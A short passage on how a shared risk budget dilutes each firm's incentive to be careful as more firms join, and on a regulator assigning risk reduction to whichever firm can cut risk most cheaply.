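That incentive weakens as more firms join. If six firms share the remaining room equally, the extra 0.6 points of risk from B reduces each firm's share by only 0.1 points. A bears only a sixth of the consequences of its own carelessness, and the other five firms bear the rest, even though they did not cause the spillover.

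The regulator also has to decide who must reduce risk when the total is too high, but it can base that decision on cost instead of blame. If A can remove 0.3 points of risk for $50 million and B would need $500 million to do the same, A should do it. The regulator could then require B to help pay, if B is in the scheme.
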